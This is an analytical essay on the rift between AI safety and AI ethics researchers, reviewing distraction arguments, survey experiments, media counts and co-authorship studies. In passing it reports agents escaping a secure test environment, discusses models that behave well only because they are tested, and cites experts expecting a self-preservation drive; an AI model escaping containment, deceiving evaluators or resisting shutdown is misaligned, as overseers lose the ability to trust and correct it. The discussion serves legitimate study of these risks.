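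A slowdown agreement and a cartel are hard to tell apart from outside because they solve the same kind of problem. In both cases, the firms are better off if all of them hold back, but each is tempted to push ahead while the others wait. Cartel members hold back production to raise their profits, while firms racing to build dangerous machines would slow down to make everyone safer. To tell which kind of agreement it was, an observer would have to look at who benefits and who checks compliance. A sincere safety agreement would let outsiders verify it and would move money from building models to testing them, whereas a cartel would have no use for inspectors and would raise prices or cut spending.

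The suit makes it harder to believe that executives risk nothing by issuing warnings, since their warnings exposed their companies to a large legal claim. A week later, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training for the second time. A pause hurts a company in a race far more than a press release does. A determined cynic could still say that news of the escape showed customers how capable the agents were. But if the cynic's theory explains both why a company speeds up and why it stops, neither action is evidence for the theory.

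### Is attention a fixed budget?

A 2023 essay in Noema argued that a focus on extinction could distract regulators, the public and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive.

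Such claims assume that people have limited attention and take cues from one another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps and finds that each needs its own proof. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have impressed people enough to increase both investment and fear of extinction. Even if the talk did attract investors, that would not show that their money made regulators neglect discrimination. The paper grants that executives could distract from present harms by fighting regulation and promoting self-regulation instead.

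Häggström describes two effects that warnings about extinction could have on concern about bias. If the public has a fixed amount of concern for AI and society, the warnings leave less of it for bias. But they might also convince people that AI deserves more concern overall, and some of the extra could go to bias. Someone who starts reading about AI because of a frightening headline may well go on to read about face recognition. Nobody can tell by argument alone which effect is larger.

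### Three survey experiments

The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 9,300 were American and 1,500 were British.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, another on its immediate harms and the third on its benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, and ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how serious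 they would be.

The existential headlines did make people more afraid of catastrophe. On a five-point scale, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction argument predicts that ratings of immediate harms would fall at the same time. They changed as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in the third study |
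| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Five of the six figures are the opposite of what the critics would predict. When researchers test many hypotheses at once, some will seem to succeed by luck, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for this. After the adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly more than chance. The fall of 0.42, the one result in the critics' favour, isn't small, but it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It appeared in the second study, where each participant rated only one outcome of each kind, and disappeared in the third, where everybody rated all of them. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

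A much smaller survey of students, summarised by AI Safety Fundamentals, found that drawing attention to AI safety increased support for work on AI ethics. The survey is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the Zurich result.

Reading about extinction does not seem to make people care less about discrimination. This answers one version of the argument, but probably not the one that matters most to critics. The participants read five headlines once, and they could rate every danger as serious. Ministers, editors and senators have to choose between dangers because their budgets, front pages and time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the agendas of institutions.

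### Newspapers, money and legislators' time

In news coverage, the evidence is against the critics' claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to identify 47,731 negative effects of AI mentioned in 16,312 English-language articles, which national news outlets in 27 countries had published between January 2022 and October 2024. Broad harms to society appeared in 50.6 percent of articles, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent, and existential risks in 7.24 percent. In a related study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), misinformation made up about a fifth of the coverage in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.

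These counts omit most of the articles the researchers found, because paywalls and missing pages made them unreadable, and some of those articles may have been influential. The counts also give a brief item as much weight as a front-page story. The percentages pool almost three years, so they could hide a few weeks in 2023 when extinction dominated coverage. Critics who worry about the climate can point out that environmental harm appeared in only 1.86 percent of articles, but nothing suggests that coverage of extinction displaced it.

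Legislators also paid attention to present harms. At Altman's hearing, senators asked about elections, jobs, privacy, languages other than English and imitations of musicians. Near the end, Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risks". The concern with present harms continued after the extinction statement, which came two weeks later. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered AI in housing, work and education as well as the most powerful models. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The committee did not, however, rule out catastrophe.

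Critics have a better case where time on the agenda or legal powers were limited. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four round tables on risk were about misuse, sudden advances in capability or loss of control, and one was about democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments could deal better with present harms. That division of work is reasonable, but it meant that heads of government spent their time on the catastrophes. Biden's order told federal agencies to write guidance on discrimination, while its most direct legal demand on AI companies was to report on very large models. In 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on frontier AI, which became its AI Safety Institute.

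It is unclear whether this money and time would otherwise have gone to present harms. Private donors kept funding the critics. In August 2023, when extinction was still in the news, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR and Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League larger grants than it had in 2021. On November 1, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations said they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms, but did not say over how many years. Häggström cites an early comparison of attention and resources before and after the spring of 2023, which pointed to a clear gain for AI ethics over the rest of the year. But interest in all areas of AI was growing, so AI ethics might have gained even more without competition from warnings of catastrophe.

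*The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) makes a subtler argument, which can't be tested with these counts. Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, fears that the word "safety" changes which solutions people think of, even when politicians use it to cover present harms. Chen takes a precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s the Truman administration promised black Americans a right to safety from "lawless" mob violence. Murakawa argues that this made police violence look lawful by contrast, and that reformers ended up improving police procedure. Chen expects that officials who see a system for monitoring workers as a safety problem will similarly audit it, and that nobody will ask whether an employer should have it at all.

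Audits are useful to both camps. According to an essay in TIME, they had already exposed bias in face recognition and might one day catch a system evading human control. Chen objects that auditing a system means assuming it will stay in use. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence could say the same about tests of frontier models.

### Present harms as cover

Talk of AI ethics can also serve the industry. Critics accused companies of ethics washing well before anyone accused them of exaggerating doom, and De and colleagues cite research finding that toolkits for AI ethics often served a symbolic purpose and changed little. Executives have also argued that talk of catastrophe is a distraction. In June 2023 Aidan Gomez, head of the language-model company Cohere, called debating extinction all the time "an absurd use of our time". That November Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global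 affairs, said that speculative predictions should not crowd out nearer problems. Meta let anyone download its models, and a licensing scheme for powerful AI would have threatened that practice.

A focus on present uses can also reduce a developer's legal duties. Perrigo reports that Microsoft and Google wanted the EU's strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to risky tasks, rather than on those that build general models. At the Senate hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and to hold companies responsible for "the harms that they're causing today". A technology critic could have said the same, but IBM sells AI to other businesses, which would share the duties under such a law.

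None of this shows that Montgomery was insincere or that the critics were wrong about discrimination. A company can profit from almost any account of AI's dangers, so it is more useful to look at what it does when safety or ethics work gets in the way of a product. If either charge is right, the company will support that work only while it has to give up little for it. Google approved dozens of papers from Timnit Gebru's team before it told her to withdraw one about its main technology.

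Safety researchers at OpenAI had a similar experience. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team. Leike then joined Anthropic, so he was still willing to work inside an AI company.

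### Safety staff in a race

Role strain, Gieryn's other kind of explanation, fits Leike's complaint better than the idea that a safety team is advertising, because advertisers don't usually denounce the product. A safety researcher at an AI company has to help release models on time and also say when a model isn't fit for release. The researcher's salary and access to the models they want to study both depend on the AI race.

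If strain shapes what staff say, we would expect them to defend being in the race and ask for someone else to slow it down. Senior employees of several leading companies did this in a joint statement in July 2026. They admitted to "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Huamani describes the statement because the lawsuit uses it as evidence. Self-interest could also explain it, since employees might protect their jobs by asking for a rule that burdens every rival equally, although someone who wanted only to protect a job could have said nothing.

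If people are under strain, some would also be expected to find that they can no longer satisfy both demands and leave. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, partly over safety, and built a company whose staff faced the same strain.

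## What do the two camps disagree about in substance?

Knowing why people in this dispute hold their views does not settle who is right. Even if nobody had money or authority at stake, the two camps would still disagree about four things: how capable AI is and will become, whether arguments and laboratory tests are evidence of a harm that has not happened, whether harm comes from a machine's goals or from the institutions that use it, and how much weight future people deserve.

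### How capable is AI, and how capable will it become?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave the starkest version of the safety case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that humans dominate the Earth because of their intelligence, so they would lose a conflict with much more intelligent machines. Companies are trying to build such machines, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no law of nature that would stop them, though they do not claim to know when the companies will succeed.

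Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argued nearly the reverse the same year in *The AI Con*. They describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text, and they think people who promise paradise and people who predict doom both promote the same exaggerated idea of what the software can do. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the term marketing. John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name for their 1956 workshop that would tie together unrelated problems, appeal to a funder and set their work apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. People now use the term for software that predicts the shapes of proteins, plays chess or matches faces. If Bender is right, nobody can say how capable "AI" is without saying which system and which task they mean.

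Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), take a position between these in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to keep improving indefinitely, but they expect its large economic effects to take decades. They compare it to electricity and the internet, and argue that an invention changes society only after companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around it. Nearly forty years passed between Edison's first power station and a clear rise in productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Caution slows adoption further in high-stakes work. One company's tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had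 already prescribed antibiotics.

Progress in AI since then has counted against people who expected weak machines. The philosopher Dan Williams, who is sceptical that superintelligence is near, collects much of the evidence in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). In 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one in July 2025. The length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubled about every seven months from 2019 and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, and a computer checked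 every step of the proof.

Williams adds that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software during 2026. The research organisation METR found that Anthropic's models had improved nearly twice as fast on benchmarks since October 2025 as before, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration.

These results overturn the claim, suggested by the parrot comparison in "Stochastic Parrots", that language models only recombine what people have already written. Nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy. The results also overturn predictions that the current approach to AI was about to stop making progress. Critics can still deny that such a model understands anything, but attackers can exploit the flaws it finds in widely used software whether or not it understands them.

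Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Either prediction could count against their view if it proved wrong. They discount one set of persuasion tests because the participants risked little or nothing. In some of those tests, people donated a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. In a convincing test, participants would have to risk more, which makes it hard to run ethically.

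The argument that adoption will be slow has survived the advances of 2026, because AI's ability to prove theorems does not change how a hospital is organised. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor added that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They call this a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. This makes it easy to defend, but it also rules out very little. A reply on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that gradual effects at first would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that believers in superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale.

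The new evidence doesn't weaken the critics' case about power and accountability. No theorem shows who should control these models, who should profit from them, or who must answer for their mistakes. With better fraud software, Michigan would have accused fewer innocent people, but officials let the software make accusations without a human check and collected the penalties. More capable systems probably make these questions more urgent, since institutions will trust them with more decisions.

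### Can an argument be evidence?

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked his colleagues when superintelligence would arrive. About two-thirds said in more than 25 years, and he concluded that few experts thought it a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" but was still worried. They argued that the danger lies in running a process more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, and does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. They also recalled that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

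Etzioni answered that scientists should judge claims about risk by data. The Rutherford story shows that experts can be wrong to rule something out, but other experts have predicted inventions that never came. His demand for data is also a fair objection to the probabilities that safety researchers assign to catastrophe. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain, an insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. An AI catastrophe has no past cases or precise model to work from, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

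Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its makers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research may establish whether it is. They think it is like the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements settled which. Nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation today would reveal whether one will happen.

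The asteroid comparison supports more research, which both camps want, but it is a weaker argument for delaying precautions. Astronomers could measure the asteroid without bringing it closer, whereas if a machine can hide its aims, the only conclusive test might be to give it power and see what it does.

Safety researchers have to show that a system will never do something, while most AI researchers have to show that it can. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls this a problem of "evidence of absence". A 99.9 percent success rate is excellent in most AI research, but safety researchers have to worry about the remaining 0.1 percent, and they cannot ethically keep testing until disaster strikes. Navaie concludes that their evidence should be unusually strong. But in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside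 audit or an external attempt to break the system. The sample was tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but the result suggests that such checks are uncommon.

In late 2026, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi called it "completely baseless" to say that AI will probably surpass people by 2030. She argued that the prediction rests on machines building cleverer machines, and that nobody can specify the steps such a machine would have to carry out. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026), Häggström objected that nobody can specify how to build something before it has been invented, so by her standard people could never expect any new technology. His objection is sound, but it only shows that forecasts of superintelligence are possible, and gives no reason to prefer a date of 2030 over 2060.

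### The machine's goals or the owner's?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger lies in the machine's goals. Engineers train a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well. They don't write its goals, and nobody can tell from the numbers what goals it has acquired. Evolution, for comparison, gave people's ancestors a taste for sugar because it helped them pass on their genes. Their descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners, which satisfy the taste without providing the energy that made it useful. In the same way, a machine trained to please people might end up with a goal that only resembled pleasing them during training. If it then became far more capable than people, they would be an obstacle to that goal. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop anyone from building such a machine.

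Narayanan and Kapoor answer with the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owner would shut it down. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, so a machine that badly misread its orders would fail long before it could threaten anyone. This is a strong reply to the story of a machine that turns the world into paperclips by taking its orders literally, but a weaker one to the case of a machine that behaves well *because* it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They expect advances in AI to make deception easier to detect as well as more capable, and they point out that testers can examine a system's internals. Navaie is less confident, because if a model can mask unsafe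 behaviour, passing a test may itself be a sign of deception.

The critics worry more about people who use AI to advance their own interests, and about the discrimination, inequality, surveillance and concentrated power that result. Bender and Hanna, who share this concern, urge readers to ask who benefits from any automated system and who is harmed by it. An AI system can contribute to all of these harms while doing exactly what its owner wants.

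In an old thought experiment credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis seizes the Earth's resources to build more computers. Claude has now helped to prove the hypothesis, and it is mildly reassuring that today's models can evidently do extraordinary mathematics without trying to take over the world. But unlike Minsky's machine, Claude presumably was not powerful enough to succeed if it had tried.

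In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) tries to bring the two concerns together. Most writers on existential risk imagine a *decisive* catastrophe, in which a superintelligent machine suddenly takes over. Kasirzadeh adds an *accumulative* one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived destroys it.

In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, and nobody can organise a response because people no longer trust officials or one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No AI in the story seeks power, and AI ethics researchers already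 study most of the causes of the disaster.

Civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that the world is now so connected that a local failure can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. The example makes a global breakdown plausible, but the world recovered from the pandemic, so it doesn't show that a breakdown would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe is by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor find Kasirzadeh's second path closer to their own view, but they think such harms are unlikely to be existential, and they put less emphasis on attackers and more on "the current path of capitalism".

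The disagreement matters for policy because a measure that reduces one danger can increase the other. If a superintelligent machine might escape control, it makes sense to let only a few closely supervised organisations build powerful AI. But if the danger is that a few organisations become too powerful, this restriction makes it worse, and governments should encourage competition and freely available models. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the two sides can compromise here, but they list measures that would help in either case, such as protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report accidents and strengthening defences against cyberattack.

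Not all critics accept the word "normal". Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, gave a talk in November 2026 titled *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts to find out why they disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety. They rated how well they knew eight technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

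The respondents' answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that it will have no goals of its own and that "we can always just turn off our AIs". Others saw future AI as an agent that might resist control. Still, 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running, whatever their final goals are. Respondents who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but familiarity accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers (a correlation of −0.23).

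Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. But their scepticism could instead be why they don't know it, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it, and people who think the fear is silly rarely learn the terms. The few safety researchers in the sample could also account for much of the pattern, because they know the terms and are worried about the risk they work on. Most of these researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also supported the survey.

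Two of Field's other results count against ignorance as a major explanation. Respondents hardly changed their minds after reading a short article, in most cases a warning about the dangers of advanced technology, although a few pages are a poor substitute for knowing a literature. And 51 percent expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, so many people accepted a large part of the concept without knowing its name. The safety researchers also knew less than their colleagues about some standard machine-learning methods. A sceptic could use Field's reasoning to conclude that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works, but would have no better evidence than Field does.

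### How much do future people count?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers in 1984 to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years.

In 2013 Nick Bostrom estimated the value of reducing the risk of human extinction. If a billion people can live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save a hundred million lives on average (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸). By this arithmetic, reducing the risk even slightly matters more than correcting almost any present injustice. Kasirzadeh thinks that such worldviews, which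 many AI ethics researchers find wrong or irrelevant, help explain the rift between the camps.

Critics can care about their grandchildren and still reject the calculation. Some philosophers hold that never coming to exist harms no one, since there is nobody to suffer the loss. Adding up lives also leaves out justice, because the total is the same whether the burdens fall on people who chose them or on people who had no say. Narayanan and Kapoor add the political objection that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

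How much this matters depends on how likely the catastrophe is. More than eight billion people are alive today, so cutting the chance of extinction in the next decade by one percentage point would save about eighty million of them on average. Only someone who thinks the risk is tiny needs to appeal to the distant future to justify prioritizing it, which supports Brennan's view that the disagreement is mainly about facts.

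### Should "AI safety" cover every harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should define "AI safety" broadly, as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This definition would put both camps in a single field. They judge a definition by whether it explains what unites the research and whether it helps to reduce harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the narrow definition of AI safety, which covers only catastrophes caused by future systems. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods apply to small harms as well as large ones. A language model can produce hate speech for the same reason it can produce bomb instructions, because its training text contained both. The narrow definition also gives other research low priority before anyone has asked how much harm that research would prevent, and it keeps the people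 who do that research out of policy discussions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want companies to stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams.

Published research may already be closer to their definition than the public debate is. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), Kasirzadeh describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, very few of which dealt explicitly with extinction. But researchers worried about extinction have published much of their work on web forums, which the review left out.

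Some safety researchers fear that work on catastrophe would lose its priority in a wider field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work.

This reply assumes that people can agree on how much harm each project would prevent. To compare an audit of hiring software with research on deceptive machines, a funder must estimate how capable AI will become, decide whether an argument is good enough evidence, judge where the danger comes from, and perhaps decide how much future people count. The camps disagree on these questions. With a shared definition, one committee could consider them together, which might be an improvement, but it would still have to settle them to decide what to fund.

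Harding and Kirk-Giannini also concede that questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally described in terms of harm, and they leave many of these questions outside AI safety. Many technology critics consider them the main questions. For example, even if a state agency corrected every error in its fraud software, citizens could still ask who gave a machine the authority to accuse them.

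## How separate are the two groups of researchers?

Three pairs of researchers have counted papers to measure how separate the two camps are. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed 95.4 percent of papers as disengaged from the other field. In November 2026 Silva and Oduro reported that 11 percent of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. All three figures depend on how the researchers decided what belonged to each camp, and each is easy to misread.

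### Who writes papers with whom?

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They listed 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, kept the papers that matched at least one, and had a language model remove those that were not mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers. They called a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled authors in the same way, based on all of each author's papers, and left out anyone with only one paper. They then linked any two of the remaining 4,564 authors who had written together, and measured homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group.

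An invented network shows how much this number depends on the labels. Ann, Bob and Cal write only about safety, and each has written with the other two, which makes three ties. Dee, Eve and Fay write only about ethics and have also all written with one another, which makes three more. Guy and Hal write about both. Guy has written with Cal and Dee, and Hal with Bob and Eve, which brings the total to ten.

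If Guy and Hal form a third group, six of the ten ties stay within a group. If somebody instead labels Guy as safety and Hal as ethics, because each leans slightly that way, Guy's tie to Cal and Hal's tie to Eve also count as staying within a group. Leaving both men out removes every tie between the camps.

| Treatment of Guy and Hal | Ties counted | Ties within a group | Homophily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
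| A third, mixed group | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| One in each camp | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Left out | 6 | 6 | 100% |

In the real network, 51 percent of the authors were mixed, so how they are handled matters a great deal. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That can't be right, because people who write a paper together share its keywords. An author who has used only safety keywords cannot have written with one who has used only ethics keywords. If the network had contained only authors with one kind of keyword, homophily would have been 100 percent, as in the last row of the table.

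Roytburg and Miller almost certainly sorted the mixed authors into one camp or the other, though they do not explain how. They report homophily of 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. If there are only two groups, then for every tie between them there are 2.77 ties within safety and 2.14 within ethics. That gives an overall figure of (2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1), or 83.1 percent, exactly as published.

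The figure therefore shows that people mostly write with others who lean the same way, many of whom have worked on both subjects. It is still well above chance, since about half of the ties would stay within a camp if people chose partners without regard to camp. But the method itself creates some of this homophily, because a joint paper adds the same keywords to each author's record, which pushes them towards the same label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by randomly shuffling the labels among the authors. Shuffling also breaks the connection between a joint paper and its authors' labels, so the check can't measure how much of the homophily comes from the method.

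### A few well-connected people

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the camps is fragile, because 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections. In their detailed results, the 5 percent are authors, not papers. They paired safety researchers with ethics researchers and found the shortest chain of co-authors linking each pair. The best-connected 5 percent of authors appeared in 88.1 percent of these chains.

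Nearly all of this concentration arises because some researchers have a great many co-authors, whichever camp anyone is in. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels, the same share of authors still carried 86.4 percent of the chains. The concentration is therefore little evidence that a handful of people are holding two hostile camps together.

The lengths of the chains show a similar pattern. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, below the 21.5 percent expected by chance. They connected 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers, but only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers. On average, then, an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety researcher than of a random ethics researcher. The ethics side looks more like a loose collection of small groups than a closed camp.

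Roytburg and Miller suggest that two complaints underlie the separation, the distraction argument and engineers' objection that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a system. Both complaints are common, but a map of co-authors can't show whether either one keeps the two groups apart.

### What counts as a safety paper?

Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords included "interpretability", "explainability", "testing" and "validation". A paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants could match that list, although most people would call it an ethics paper. "Transparency" was an ethics keyword, while "AI transparency" was a safety keyword.

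Silva and Oduro used a narrower definition of AI safety, which covered research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. They classified most work on the reliability of ordinary software separately. For 4,317 papers that appeared in both collections, they agreed with 81.1 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27.3 percent of the safety labels. They had classified most of the other "safety" papers as reliability or general machine learning. "AI safety" therefore refers to largely different groups of people in the two studies, and many of the safety researchers in Roytburg and Miller's network may have no particular interest in AI escaping human control.

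Some of this vagueness was deliberate. David Krueger, in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, recalls that people adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015 to make research on extinction respectable by grouping it with problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. When he joined Britain's AI Safety Institute as a research director, his fellow director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI "existential safety" researcher, a difference that a list of keywords would have trouble detecting.

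### Which harms count?

Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether safety research deals with racism against Black people. They used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers, and found that the share about safety rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11.3 percent mentioned harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 percent of ethics papers.

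The gap partly reflects how Silva and Oduro defined harm to people. They told the model not to count catastrophic risk alone or unspecified "harmful content". A paper about preventing human extinction would therefore count as not mentioning harm to people. The figure shows that safety abstracts rarely discuss anyone in particular, but it can't show that safety researchers don't care what happens to people.

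They also assigned papers on social bias in language models to ethics, unless a paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem of the most capable models. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this makes one of their findings, that research on race counts as ethics, "partly true by construction", so they looked for evidence that did not depend on the labels. The best evidence was where papers appeared. Three ethics conferences published 55 percent of the 254 papers focused on race, though they published only 2.5 percent of the whole collection. Four large machine-learning conferences, which published more than three-quarters of the collection, published 30 of the papers on race.

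Some of the race papers were about safety researchers' own methods. Several found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make a model behave well, worked badly for speakers of African American English. Because these findings were presented as ethics research, someone who builds such filters and reads only safety papers could easily miss the problem.

Few of the safety papers were about catastrophe either. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or keeping control of an untrusted model. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Much of the work on catastrophe appears on web forums and company websites, which Silva and Oduro did not count. Still, most people who publish safety research at these conferences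 seem to do engineering that has little to do with the public argument over extinction.

### The conference that invites both camps

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) brings both camps to the same meetings. Roytburg and Miller, who presented their paper at its second conference in 2026, praised the association but observed that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics into separate tracks.

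For *Studying People to Study AI*, Jessica Bo and five colleagues recruited most of their participants through the same conference. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, mainly about why the field does so little research with human participants. Interviewees liked having a place to meet, but one said that "the safety groups have money and presence". Another thought the opportunities to bring the fields together were superficial and "didn't quite work this year".

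Bo and colleagues sorted the 93 people by their main kind of research instead of by camp. The groups were technical, sociotechnical (studying technology together with the people who use it), governance, and normative (which includes philosophy). Of these people, 77 said they belonged to more than one group. Technical researchers worked across disciplines least often and valued studies of people less than sociotechnical researchers did.

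But the groups hardly differed about how serious the dangers are. The survey described four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction, and respondents on average rated both as high. The only clear disagreement was that governance researchers thought the four risks more imminent than the others did. This counts against the idea that researchers ignore the other camp's subject because they consider it unimportant. However, people who choose to attend a conference on safe and ethical AI are probably unusually open to both concerns, so the result may not hold for researchers who don't attend.

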